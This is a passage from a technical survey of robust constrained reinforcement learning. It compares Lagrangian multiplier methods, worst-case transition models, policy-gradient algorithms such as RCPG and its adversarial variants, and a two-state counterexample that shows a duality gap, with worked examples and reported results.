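The convergence theorem concerns the evaluation of one policy at one multiplier. Both critic updates are contractions, for the reason given in the previous section. If the initial errors are at most $e_r$ for reward and $e_c$ for cost, then after $k$ exact passes the error in the combined value is at most

$$\gamma^k\,(e_r+\lambda e_c).$$

The combined value therefore converges to the policy's worst-case reward minus $\lambda$ times its worst-case cost. A large $\lambda$ also magnifies any error in the cost critic. At $\lambda=100$, an error of 0.1 in estimated cost changes the combined value by 10.

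The paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that the update is a contraction in the combined value alone, which is false. In the previous section's example, reward and cost are both 10 in one possible next state and both 0 in the other. At $\lambda=1$ the combined value is 0 in both states, just as it would be if all four numbers were 0. Yet the worst-case backup gives $-4$ before discounting, whereas with four zeros it gives 0. A contraction could not produce different outputs from identical combined values. The paper's appendix proves the contraction for the cost update and includes a remark that the combined operator still needs a proof. The error does little harm in practice, because the learner keeps both critics and each converges.

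A bigger gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover policy improvement. Acting greedily on correct values of $Q_\lambda$ can still pick the wrong policy, as it did in the A/B example, because the right weight $\lambda$ on cost differs between states. D4PG and DMPO improve the policy gradually, but they also apply the same $\lambda$ in every state.

The theorem doesn't cover the multiplier update either. The overshoot is the correct slope for adjusting $\lambda$ while the policy stays fixed, but finding the best multiplier requires the best policy for each multiplier tried. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes Borkar's 2005 proof that, for a single known model, a learner can approximate this by changing the multiplier much more slowly than the policy and the critics.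 Slowing down the multiplier doesn't help R3C if its policy step converges to the wrong policy. Even an exact search for the multiplier can leave a duality gap.

### Protecting only the cost, or averaging the reward

Mankowitz and colleagues call their milder objective RC (for "robust constraint"). It evaluates reward under the nominal model $\bar P$ and only cost under the worst one:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi,\bar P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{P'\in\mathcal{U}}J_c(\pi,P')\le\beta.$$

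They recommend RC where model errors are expected to affect the constraint much more than the reward. In the push-off example, RC would estimate the policy's reward at 9 and its cost at 3, while R3C estimates them at 8 and 3. Both impose the same safety requirement, but the policy may earn less reward than RC estimates if the nominal model is wrong.

A third version, called soft-robust, keeps the worst case for cost but averages over the transition models when estimating reward. The averaging rule comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019). It averages the transition probabilities at each step, which gives a single ordinary transition model and therefore an ordinary Bellman equation.

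Averaging the models differs from averaging a policy's results over them. Suppose a robot needs ten clean strides in a row, and the probability of a clean stride is 0.8 under one model and 1 under another, with equal weights. The averaged model has a probability of 0.9 per stride, which gives about a 35 percent chance of success. But if one of the two models holds throughout, the average chance of success is about 55 percent, because the robot never fails under the second model. Averaging the results would better describe a fixed but unknown floor, but it leads to the multi-model problem of the previous section, which is NP-hard. The soft-robust rule avoids that difficulty by treating the floor as if it changed at random at each step.

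### Acting in one simulator and borrowing next states from others

To apply the minimum and the maximum, the learner needs the next states that an action would produce under different physics. Mankowitz and colleagues reused a method from the 2019 work to get them. The agent always acts in the nominal simulator. At each step, three training simulators apply the same action from the same state, and each returns its own next state. The learner stores these with the nominal next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps. When it updates the critics, it takes the lowest reward value and the highest cost value among the alternatives.

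One of the three training simulators always had the nominal physics. For the two-legged walker, for example, the thigh lengths were 0.225 (the nominal value), 0.20 and 0.17. The 2019 experiments had given similar results with larger sets, and the team used three to save computation.

The method suits MuJoCo, the physics engine behind these tasks, because MuJoCo is deterministic, so a single next state fully describes a simulator's response to an action. If next states were random, the lowest of three sampled values would reflect chance as well as unfavorable physics, and would on average be lower than the worst-case expectation.

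A more serious limitation is that the alternative physics lasts for only one step at a time, after which the agent continues from the nominal next state. It never takes fifty consecutive steps on shorter legs, so the critics have to extrapolate to the postures such a walk would produce.

### Results on unfamiliar physics

The six-task comparison from the first section used five random seeds. In three tasks, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, with changes to the cart's friction, the joint's friction or the pole's mass. In two others, the walker had to walk with altered thighs or torso, and in the last, a four-legged robot had to walk with altered shins. Mankowitz and colleagues tested each policy on nine physics settings not used in its training, or ten for the four-legged robot. In the averages below, overshoot is the amount by which average cost per episode exceeds the budget, or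 zero if the cost is within budget.

| Training objective | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, no robustness | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Robust cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Averaged reward, robust cost | 723 | 0.12 | not run | not run |
| Robust reward and cost (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

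Robustness for reward alone hardly changed the overshoot, while robustness for cost alone removed more than a third of it. R3C did best on both measures with both algorithms. Its gain in return is more convincing for DMPO (154 points) than for D4PG (61 points), where the gain is smaller than the reported spread for either the conventional learner (93 points) or R3C (78 points).

The robust learners received more next states than the conventional one, which might explain part of their advantage. The 2019 work tested this explanation in tasks without a budget. The conventional learner still performed poorly compared with the robust ones when given many more, and more varied, samples.

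An average overshoot of 0.10 is still about as large as most of the budgets. It doesn't refute the worst-case approach, however, because 39 of the 55 held-out settings lay outside the range of the training values. Every test of the four-legged robot, for instance, used longer shins than any in training. An uncertainty set protects only against the models in it, so the experiment mostly measured how well the policies extrapolated. The soft-robust learner was competitive overall but performed worse when the changes were large.

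On the walker with altered thighs, however, both RC and R3C kept the cost far below its limit, in both the nominal simulator and a held-out one. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such policies may be too conservative, since using more of the allowed cost might have earned more reward.

In the same task, the multiplier quickly fell to zero for the learners without robust cost, as it should once the constraint no longer binds. For RC and R3C it stayed noisy and above zero, even though the measured cost was within the budget. Mankowitz and colleagues explain that the agent learns to satisfy the constraint in the nominal simulator, where it acts, but may not satisfy it in the other models, for which it has only single next states. The multiplier responds to estimated worst-case cost, and the agent never completes a run in the other models that could correct that estimate.

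Some of the noise would probably remain with better data, because learned multipliers oscillate even with a single model. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to sensitive settings and delay. The delay arises because the update accumulates past overshoot, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops below the budget. By then, the multiplier may already be too high.

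### Setting the price by hand

Keeping the multiplier fixed removes the oscillation, but the designer has to find the right value. In the first section's example of a robot that can run or walk, a multiplier below 0.6 makes the robot always run, which exceeds the budget, and one above 0.6 makes it always walk, which leaves the budget unused.

A poorly chosen multiplier has a large effect in the robotics suite too. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, compared fixed multipliers using D4PG without model uncertainty. With no penalty, the average return was 928 and the overshoot 0.49. A multiplier of 0.1 gave 907 and 0.27, and a multiplier of 1 gave 684 and 0.17. At 100, the return was 315, about two-thirds lower than with no penalty, yet the overshoot was 0.20, slightly higher than with a multiplier of 1. Some overshoot was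 unavoidable because the averages include tasks whose budgets no policy could meet.

A small change in the cap on the multiplier can determine whether a policy meets its cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies from recorded data, using a learned multiplier that cannot exceed a set cap. It reports that in a drone task, the average cost was more than 13 times the limit with a cap of 2 and less than a quarter of the limit with a cap of 5. In tasks that were already safe, high caps could reduce the reward.

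Tuning a fixed multiplier on the task itself does not reliably keep the cost within its limit. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, each with one known simulator. The best value varied with both the task and the cost limit, even though they had rescaled the gradients so that a multiplier of 1 always gave reward and cost equal influence. They then trained again with the best multiplier for each task at each of two limits. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of these 16 cases, while in one navigation task with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier led to a cost of under 5. A multiplier learned with the simple update above exceeded the limit in 4 cases, and by smaller amounts, at most 11 percent of the limit.

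The right multiplier also depends on the size of the uncertainty set. In the A/B example, if the designer knows that the probability of reaching A is 0.5, the best policy at a multiplier of 0.8 pushes in both states, and its cost of 6.0 is well within the budget of 7.5. If the probability can instead be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, pushing in both states is still best at that multiplier, even when both worst cases are calculated correctly. But its worst-case cost is 8.0, which exceeds the budget, so a designer who widens the set must recalibrate the multiplier.

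A fixed multiplier is easier to defend when the limit itself is soft. Calian and colleagues give the examples of energy use in a control system, where exceeding a target is wasteful but not catastrophic, and of a product manager who doesn't want a metric to fall by more than roughly a certain percentage. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on fixed penalties in deep learning, also accepts them for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, but objects to them for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering the penalty relaxes such a requirement just as raising the limit would, but it can look like routine tuning, and nobody has to state what level of safety the system should reach.

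Publishing the rule for choosing the multiplier partly answers this objection. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight multipliers from 0.3 to 1000 in each environment. It discards the lowest multiplier at which average return falls to 75 percent or less of its unpenalised level, along with all higher ones. Among the remaining multipliers whose return is not clearly below the unpenalised level, it chooses the one with the fewest violations. Others can check and repeat this procedure, but it prioritises reward, so the resulting policy may not meet a budget.

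To meet a hard budget, a designer can train one policy for each of several multipliers, calculate each policy's worst-case cost, and keep the one with the highest worst-case reward among those within budget. If the calculation is exact, the chosen policy is safe regardless of how the designer picked its multiplier. This works well in the A/B example because a wide range of multipliers leads to pushing only in B, the best deterministic choice. But every multiplier requires a full training run. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven runs to make a neural network sparse enough but not too sparse.

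More training runs with different fixed multipliers don't always produce a policy that meets the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the passage between them. If one region has a higher weight, the agent gains nothing by visiting the other, and if the weights are equal, it still loses nothing by ignoring one of them. No fixed weights can make it visit both, although choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task.

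## Policy gradients: which worst-case model to train against

A policy gradient measures how a small change in the policy affects the total reward or cost from the start of the task, so unlike a greedy step, it accounts for how often the agent reaches each state. When that total is a worst case, the learner also needs to choose a transition model under which to measure the change. The main methods use different models, and the choice can determine whether the trained policy stays within its budget.

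### The slope of a worst-case total

Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Under a known model $P$, the gradient of the total reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta,P)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_r(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the visit weight of state $s$ and $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after action $a$. The learner takes a small step in this direction, estimates the gradient again and repeats. It doesn't have to compute the sums. It can run the policy and make each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

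In the robust problem, a change in $\theta$ affects the total directly and also through the adversary, which may respond with a different model. The envelope theorem shows that the second effect drops out. The total is already at its minimum over the models, so a slight shift of the worst-case model has no first-order effect on it. If $P_r$ is the only model that is worst for the current policy's reward, then

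$$\nabla_\theta\min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi_\theta,P)=\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta,P)\big|_{P=P_r}.$$

The learner can therefore hold the worst-case model fixed, compute an ordinary policy gradient under it, and find the new worst-case model after updating the policy. The same holds for the cost, which has its own worst-case model $P_c$.

In the A/B example, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the probabilities of pushing in states A and B. The worst-case reward is $3+0.6x_A+1.4x_B$ and the worst-case cost is $7+0.7x_A+0.3x_B$. At a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian has a slope of $-0.1$ in $x_A$ and $1.1$ in $x_B$, so a gradient learner stops pushing in A and pushes in B. This is the best policy at that multiplier, whereas the greedy step pushed in both states.

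The formula fails where several models tie for worst. Suppose that pushing in A earns 2, B always earns 1, and there are no other rewards. If the agent pushes in A less than half the time, A is the less valuable state, so the worst-case probability of A is 0.7 and the slope is 1.4. If it pushes more than half the time, B is less valuable, so the probability of A drops to 0.3 and the slope to 0.6. The worst-case reward therefore has a kink at exactly one half. When the slopes on either side of a kink have opposite signs, the kink is a peak, and a learner with a fixed step size will keep stepping past it because the gradient doesn't shrink as the learner approaches.

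Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derive these one-sided slopes for fixed-length tasks without a budget. Their uncertainty sets limit how much probability moves and how far. The slope of the worst-case reward in any direction is the lowest slope among the tied models. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they also give a method that accounts for all the tied models. It never lowers the worst-case value, and its limit points are policies that no small change can improve to first order.

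### One model for both totals

In 2020, Russel and colleagues published the first policy gradient for the robust constrained problem, Robust Constrained Policy Gradient (RCPG). At each step of a simulated run, the learner uses its estimates of future totals to find the worst next-state probabilities in the uncertainty set, then samples the next state from them. Afterwards it works backwards through the run, adding up the discounted reward $g_r$ and cost $g_c$ from each step onwards. In terms of reward, the updates are

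$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\,(g_r-\lambda g_c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(g_c-\beta).$$

(The 2020 pseudocode has the wrong signs for a paper that minimises costs: it picks the model with the lowest cost and steps uphill.)

The reward and cost totals come from the same run, and so from the same model, which the designer chooses to be worst for either reward or cost. In the A/B example with a budget of 7.5, the agent goes to A with probability 0.3 under the model that is worst for reward. Pushing in both states has a cost of only 4.0 under that model, so the multiplier falls to zero and the learner keeps pushing in both. But the policy's worst-case cost is 8.0, which is over the budget.

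Training against the model that is worst for cost keeps the policy within budget here. However, under that model pushing yields 2 units of reward per unit of cost in both A and B, so training does not favor B over A. Depending on how the policy splits its pushing between the two, its guaranteed reward can be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.6.

In their 2021 version, Russel and colleagues proved that RCPG converges to a locally optimal policy, but they assumed much of the conclusion. They assumed that the averaged policy updates converge to a single point from any start for every multiplier, and that the multiplier also converges to a single point from any start. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with $\theta$, which fails where models tie for worst, because the worst-case model can jump there.

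The 2020 test used an inventory task, in which the agent orders stock to meet random demand. Russel and colleagues plotted the returns without giving numerical values and did not report the constraint costs. The robust learner earned more with a constraint than without one. A constraint only rules policies out, so it can't raise the best achievable worst-case return. Either training had not found the best policies, or the plotted returns were not worst cases.

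In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miao and Zou criticise RCPG for ignoring that the worst-case model depends on the policy. They conclude that its update isn't the gradient of the worst-case value and may not improve the policy. The envelope theorem answers much of this objection. Hafsi and colleagues show that holding the model fixed when differentiating gives the correct gradient if the worst case is unique. RCPG does sample its runs from a worst-case model, but its more serious fault is that it uses the same model for both total reward and total constraint cost.

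### A model that is worst for the Lagrangian

Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, makes three other criticisms of RCPG. It guards against the worst case for either the reward or the cost, although the learner is optimising a combination of both. It also trains the policy against the worst case from the start, which may prevent it from learning the task at all. Finally, its worst-case model changes abruptly when recomputed. If the critic wrongly rates some state as the worst, the new model sends the agent there too often from every state and action.

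His first remedy, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, changes only how the learner picks the next-state probabilities:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[V_r(s')-\lambda V_c(s')\big].$$

This is the same worst case as in combined value iteration, so reward and cost still share a model.

The second remedy, Adversarial RCPG, addresses all three criticisms by training the adversary as a second neural network, which takes a state and an action and outputs probabilities for the next state. The network starts from the nominal model, and each update makes next states with a low value of $V_r-\lambda V_c$ more likely. A second multiplier penalises the network for leaving the uncertainty set. The algorithm measures the network's distance from the nominal model at randomly drawn states and actions. If it used only those in the current run, the adversary could lower the penalty by steering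 the agent to states where the network's predictions are close to the nominal ones.

Bossens proves that the two updates follow the gradients of the Lagrangian for the policy and for the adversary, but he doesn't prove that training converges. He tested the methods on an inventory task and two navigation tasks on a five-by-five grid, with 20 training runs each. In the first navigation task, entering any of six grey cells had a cost of 1, and the budget was 3. The second added red cells with ten times the cost of its grey cells. For the tests, he then changed the demand for stock, the chance that a move succeeds, or the place where it ends. The scores below are the average return minus 500 for every unit of cost over the budget.

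| Test | Adversarial | Worst for Lagrangian | Worst for reward | Worst for cost | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Navigation 1, unreliable moves | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Navigation 1, shifted moves | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Navigation 2, unreliable moves | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Navigation 2, worst-case moves | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

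Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test. Most of its advantage probably comes from its gradual training, because the version that computes the worst case for the Lagrangian directly has the same objective and beat the non-robust learner in only two of the five tests. In the first navigation task, no version of RCPG without the learned adversary found a path to the goal. The version trained against the worst case for cost stayed within budget under unreliable moves by avoiding the grey cells, but it got no closer to the goal. That version had the best scores in the second task, where safety was the harder part.

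### Two models and two gradients

Wang and colleagues instead compute one gradient under the model that is worst for reward and another under the model that is worst for cost. Writing $J_r^{-}$ for the worst-case reward and $J_c^{+}$ for the worst-case cost, their robust primal-dual method alternates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_\lambda\big(J_c^{+}-\beta-b_t\lambda\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J_r^{-}-\lambda\nabla_\theta J_c^{+}\big).$$

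The term $b_t\lambda$ steadies the multiplier by pulling it gently towards zero, and fades during training. The multiplier also has a cap. If some policy stays below the budget by a margin $\zeta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best multiplier is at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. For example, this limit is 40 when $\zeta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

The convergence proof needs gradients that change smoothly, so Wang and colleagues have to remove the kinks. They do this for the contamination set, where the adversary moves the agent to the least valuable state with probability $\varepsilon$. A kink occurs when two states tie for least valuable. They replace the minimum with the soft minimum

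$$-\frac1\tau\log\sum_{s'}e^{-\tau v(s')},$$

whose gradient spreads the jump over nearly tied states. At $\tau=10$, if two states have values of 0 and 0.1 and all others are far higher, the jump goes to the first with probability 0.73 and to the second with probability 0.27. With $S$ states, the soft minimum is below the true minimum by at most $\log(S)/\tau$. It never exceeds it, so the smoothing errs on the side of caution.

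Contamination sets also let the learner estimate the gradient without a simulator of the worst case. Let $B(s)$ be the part of the gradient that accrues between a start in $s$ and the adversary's first jump. Until that jump the agent moves under the nominal model. If $w$ is the state the adversary sends it to, the full gradient is

$$B(s)+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,B(w).$$

The second term covers everything after the first jump. Smoothing replaces $B(w)$ with an average over states, using the soft-minimum weights.

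With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations to reach a point where the updates are smaller than $2\epsilon$. Small steps no longer help much at this stationary point, but the policy may still be far from the best one. It exceeds the budget by at most $2\epsilon$ according to the main text, or $4\epsilon$ according to the appendix's proof, provided the multiplier isn't at its cap. When learning from samples, each iteration needs value estimates accurate to about $\epsilon^2$. These take on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples per iteration, so the whole run takes about $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples.

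The tests covered randomly generated decision processes and small standard tasks, including a frozen lake with holes and a taxi on a five-by-five map. The adversary took over on 20 or 30 percent of steps. Wang and colleagues give the results only as plots. In the worst case, the non-robust learner violated the constraint, while their method and a simpler robust method both met it, and their method earned more reward than the simpler one. In most of these tasks the constrained quantity was a random number assigned to each state and action, so the tests provide little evidence about realistic safety limits.

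The simpler method combined robust value estimates with an ordinary policy gradient, which weights states by how often the agent visits them in the nominal model. In the A/B example with a nominal probability of 0.5, these weights are equal, so the method pushes in both states for any multiplier below 2, as the greedy step does. The comparison therefore supports using the right visit weights, but it doesn't show how RCPG would have performed, because the simpler method was not RCPG itself.

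### How a shared model can miss a violation

A shared model is less pessimistic than two separate ones. In the A/B example, the outcome of Bossens's objective depends on the starting multiplier. If the multiplier starts below 1, landing in A raises the Lagrangian because the reward of 10 outweighs the penalty, so the adversary keeps the probability of A at 0.3. The measured cost is then at most 4.0, and the multiplier falls to zero. If the multiplier starts above 1, landing in A lowers the Lagrangian, so the adversary raises the probability of A to 0.7 and the measured cost is the true worst case. The multiplier then settles near 2 if it changes slowly.

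| Training model in the A/B example | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost (budget 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for reward | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst for cost | 3.4 to 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Worst for Lagrangian, multiplier starts below 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst for Lagrangian, multiplier starts above 1 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Separate models for reward and cost | 4.6 | 7.5 |

With separate models, the only stationary point is the best policy, which always pushes in B and pushes in A with probability 2/7. Bossens started the multiplier at 50 in the inventory task and at 1 in the navigation tasks. A high starting value makes the adversary target the cost early in training, but it gives no guarantee once the multiplier has fallen. A designer who trains against a shared model should therefore compute the finished policy's worst-case cost separately.

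### Mirror descent with a learned adversary

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed the adversarial approach into a method with convergence rates. Mirror descent, in its basic form, multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q_\lambda(s,a)}.$$

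If two actions are equally likely and their penalised values are 1 and 0, a step with $\eta=1$ changes their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, respectively. The adversary takes similarly limited steps in the opposite direction, within the uncertainty set. One version also adds the latest constraint violation to the multiplier before using it, so the penalty changes immediately rather than only after violations accumulate.

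With exact gradients and a fixed multiplier, the gap to the best worst-case Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, apart from the adversary's error. It shrinks exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, though the bonus may change which policy is best. When the learner estimates values from samples, about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples are enough to reduce the average error to order $\epsilon$, assuming the adversary's gradients are exact.

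The sample-based theorem also assumes a very small uncertainty set. Up to a constant factor, its radius can be at most $(1-\gamma)/(\alpha\log A)$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\alpha=2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^3$ for a single constraint. With four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is about 0.00004. By comparison, the radius in the first section's example was 0.05, even with ten thousand observations of every state and action.

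As written, Bossens and Nitanda's objective enforces the budget under every model. The adversary chooses the multiplier as well as the model, so a policy that exceeds the budget under any model incurs an unlimited penalty. But the algorithm holds the multiplier fixed while it searches for the model, so the bound on cost applies to the average over training, with each policy measured under the shared model of its own iteration. In the A/B example, pushing in both states at a multiplier of zero would satisfy that bound.

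They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's speed, and on managing an inventory of one or three products. Each figure below is the return after the longer of two training periods, minus a penalty for cost over the budget. Both learners use mirror descent and the faster-reacting multiplier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the adversary.

| Task | Not robust, average | Robust, average | Not robust, worst test | Robust, worst test |
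|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 35.0 | 36.5 | −28.3 | 13.1 |
| One-product inventory | −838.0 | −838.0 | −938.8 | −939.7 |
| Three-product inventory | −1,146 | −928 | −4,664 | −3,118 |

On the pole task, the adversary hardly changed the average result but considerably improved the worst one. With three products, it improved both, and the policy met all the constraints except under the largest changes to the model. With one product, it made no difference, and several simpler constrained learners without an adversary also scored about −838. The return in that case averaged about 67, so nearly all of the score is the penalty for exceeding the budget.

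## Why no multiplier may yield the best safe policy

In the A/B example, a learner that uses separate worst-case models and adjusts its multiplier reaches the best safe policy. In other robust tasks, such a learner cannot reach it even with exact computation, because the best safe policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at any multiplier.

### Why multipliers work with one model

Suppose we plot every policy as a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, all points on a line of slope $\lambda$ have the same Lagrangian. Maximising the Lagrangian means sliding this line up to the last policy it touches. A higher multiplier makes the line steeper, so it touches a policy with a lower cost.

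With one known model, the points form a convex set, meaning the straight segment between any two of them stays inside the set. This is because any weighted average of two policies' visit weights satisfies the same balance equations as the originals, so some stationary policy has these averaged weights. Its reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the two policies' rewards and costs. For the robot that runs or walks, the upper edge of the set is the segment from walking (cost 0, reward 4) to running (cost 10, reward 10). A line of slope 0.6 lies along this edge and touches the point for the best policy under a budget of 5, whose reward is 7.

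The upper edge of a convex set has no dents, so at every budget some line touches the edge without cutting through the set. Its slope is the right multiplier. At the lowest achievable cost, the only such line may be vertical, which would require an infinite multiplier. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring that some policy have a cost strictly below the budget.

For any set of models, a feasible policy's cost is at most the budget, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. The maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore at least the best feasible reward for every multiplier. The lowest of these maxima over all multipliers, called the dual value, is an upper bound on the reward of any safe policy. Strong duality means that this bound is exact. If the upper edge has a dent at the budget, the dual value lies on the straight line that bridges the dent, and the duality gap is the dent's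 depth at that point.

For robust problems without a budget, Grand-Clément uses "strong duality" to mean that the best guaranteed reward is the same whether the agent commits to a policy first or the adversary commits to a transition model first. This equality involves no multiplier and does not imply the equality needed here.

### Where the argument breaks

The averaging step relies on both policies' visit weights satisfying the same balance equations, which depend on the transition model. If the two policies have different worst-case models, the average of their visit weights may not be the visit weights, under any model in the set, of a policy whose worst-case reward and cost equal the averages of theirs.

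The step can fail even if all policies share one worst-case model for reward and another for cost. Averaging the visit weights under the reward's model gives a stationary policy with the averaged reward, and averaging them under the cost's model gives a different policy with the averaged cost. There may be no single policy with both.

Arnob Ghosh pointed out in 2024 that the standard proof therefore does not carry over to robust problems. Strong duality can still hold, as it does in the A/B example, because the agent's decisions there do not affect which states it visits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does not always hold by giving a task that has a duality gap.

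### A counterexample with two states

The task has two states, which we can picture as a machine running or resting. Each step spent running earns a reward of 1. From the running state, the agent can keep running or try to rest, and an attempt to rest succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of rest, the machine always runs again. It starts out running, and the discount factor is 0.5.

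Ma and colleagues write the constraint as a second reward that must reach a threshold. Each step of rest earns 1, and the worst-case discounted total must be at least 0.1. Since the discounted steps add up to 2, this is equivalent to a cost of 1 per running step with a budget of 1.9. The multiplier becomes a bonus for each unit of rest.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent tries to rest when it is running, and $u$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The balance equations give

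$$\text{running}=\frac{4}{2+qu},\qquad \text{rest}=\frac{2qu}{2+qu}.$$

The reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed ($u=0.75$), and rest is lowest when they usually fail ($u=0.25$). The worst-case totals are therefore

$$R(q)=\frac{16}{8+3q},\qquad C(q)=\frac{2q}{8+q}.$$

To guarantee a rest of 0.1, the agent must try with probability at least $8/19$, or about 0.42. Trying more often lowers the reward, so the best stationary policy has $q=8/19$ and earns $19/11$, or about 1.727.

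The Lagrangian is $R(q)+\lambda\,(C(q)-0.1)$, where $\lambda$ is the bonus per unit of rest. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, the Lagrangian rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at $q=0$ or $q=1$. Never trying is best when $\lambda$ is below $27/11$ (about 2.45), but it gives no rest. Always trying is best when $\lambda$ is above $27/11$, but it gives more rest than necessary. At exactly $27/11$, the two policies tie and every policy in between is worse.

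| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case rest | Lagrangian at a bonus of 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to rest | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.755 |
| Always try to rest | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |
| Try with probability 8/19 at every step | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |

The dual value is 1.755 and the best stationary policy earns 1.727, so the duality gap is about 0.027. The highest reward for a guaranteed rest of $c$ is $(2-c)/(1+c)$, and the gap arises because this edge curves below the straight line between its ends. If we measured reward and rest under the same success probability, they would add up to 2 for every policy, the edge would be straight, and the gap would disappear. Different worst-case models for reward and rest are enough to create the gap. The adversary does not need to react to the policy, since the two models are the same for all policies.

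Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with a threshold of 1 and report a gap of $21/22$. That number is wrong, because no policy can guarantee a rest of more than $2/9$. At a threshold of 1, their formula for the best policy has the agent try with a probability of 8. The sign of the gap is also wrong, since they define the gap as the best feasible value minus the dual value, which can never be positive. The version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2025 has the same example. But their formulas are correct for thresholds up to $2/9$, so the conclusion that strong duality can fail still holds.

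The gap of 0.027 is only 1.6 percent of the best safe reward, and no other threshold in this task produces a noticeably larger gap. Even with other discount factors and ranges of success probabilities, the gap in tasks of this form is always below 9 percent of the reward for never resting. This limit holds for the two-state design, but the example gives no upper bound for robust constrained problems in general.

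A designer who relies on multipliers can also lose more than the gap. A search over multipliers returns one of the two extreme policies, and only "always try" is safe. It earns 1.455, which is 0.27 less than the best stationary policy, a loss ten times the gap. At the critical bonus, the Lagrangian is lowest at $q\approx0.45$, and its value at the best stationary policy is almost as low.

Ma and colleagues caution that a method that updates the policy and the multiplier together may still converge when there is a duality gap. In this task, though, a gradient learner that adjusts its multiplier slowly would cycle between two extreme policies. While it never tries to rest, the bonus rises, but small changes to the policy don't help until the bonus reaches 3. The learner then moves all the way to "always try". This gives it more rest than it needs, so the bonus falls. The learner keeps this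 policy until the bonus drops to about 2.01, then returns to never trying. It spends 45 percent of its time at one extreme and 55 percent at the other, and passes through the best stationary policy only while moving between them.

The bonus for surplus rest causes this failure. According to Kitamura and colleagues, Ghosh proposed penalising only the amount by which a policy violates the constraint. In the two-state task, any such penalty above $30/11$ (about 2.73) per unit of missing rest makes $q=8/19$ the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues object that Ghosh assumes a method for optimising the penalised objective but doesn't provide one. Optimising it is easy with one unknown, but harder in general because the objective still combines totals from different models.

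### Drawing a policy at the start

The machine's owner can reach the dual value by randomising differently. Before each run, the owner picks "always try" with probability 0.45 or "never try" with probability 0.55, and the agent follows that policy for the entire run. The average worst-case rest is $0.45\times0.222=0.1$. The average worst-case reward is $0.45\times1.455+0.55\times2=1.755$, which is 0.027 more than the best stationary policy earns.

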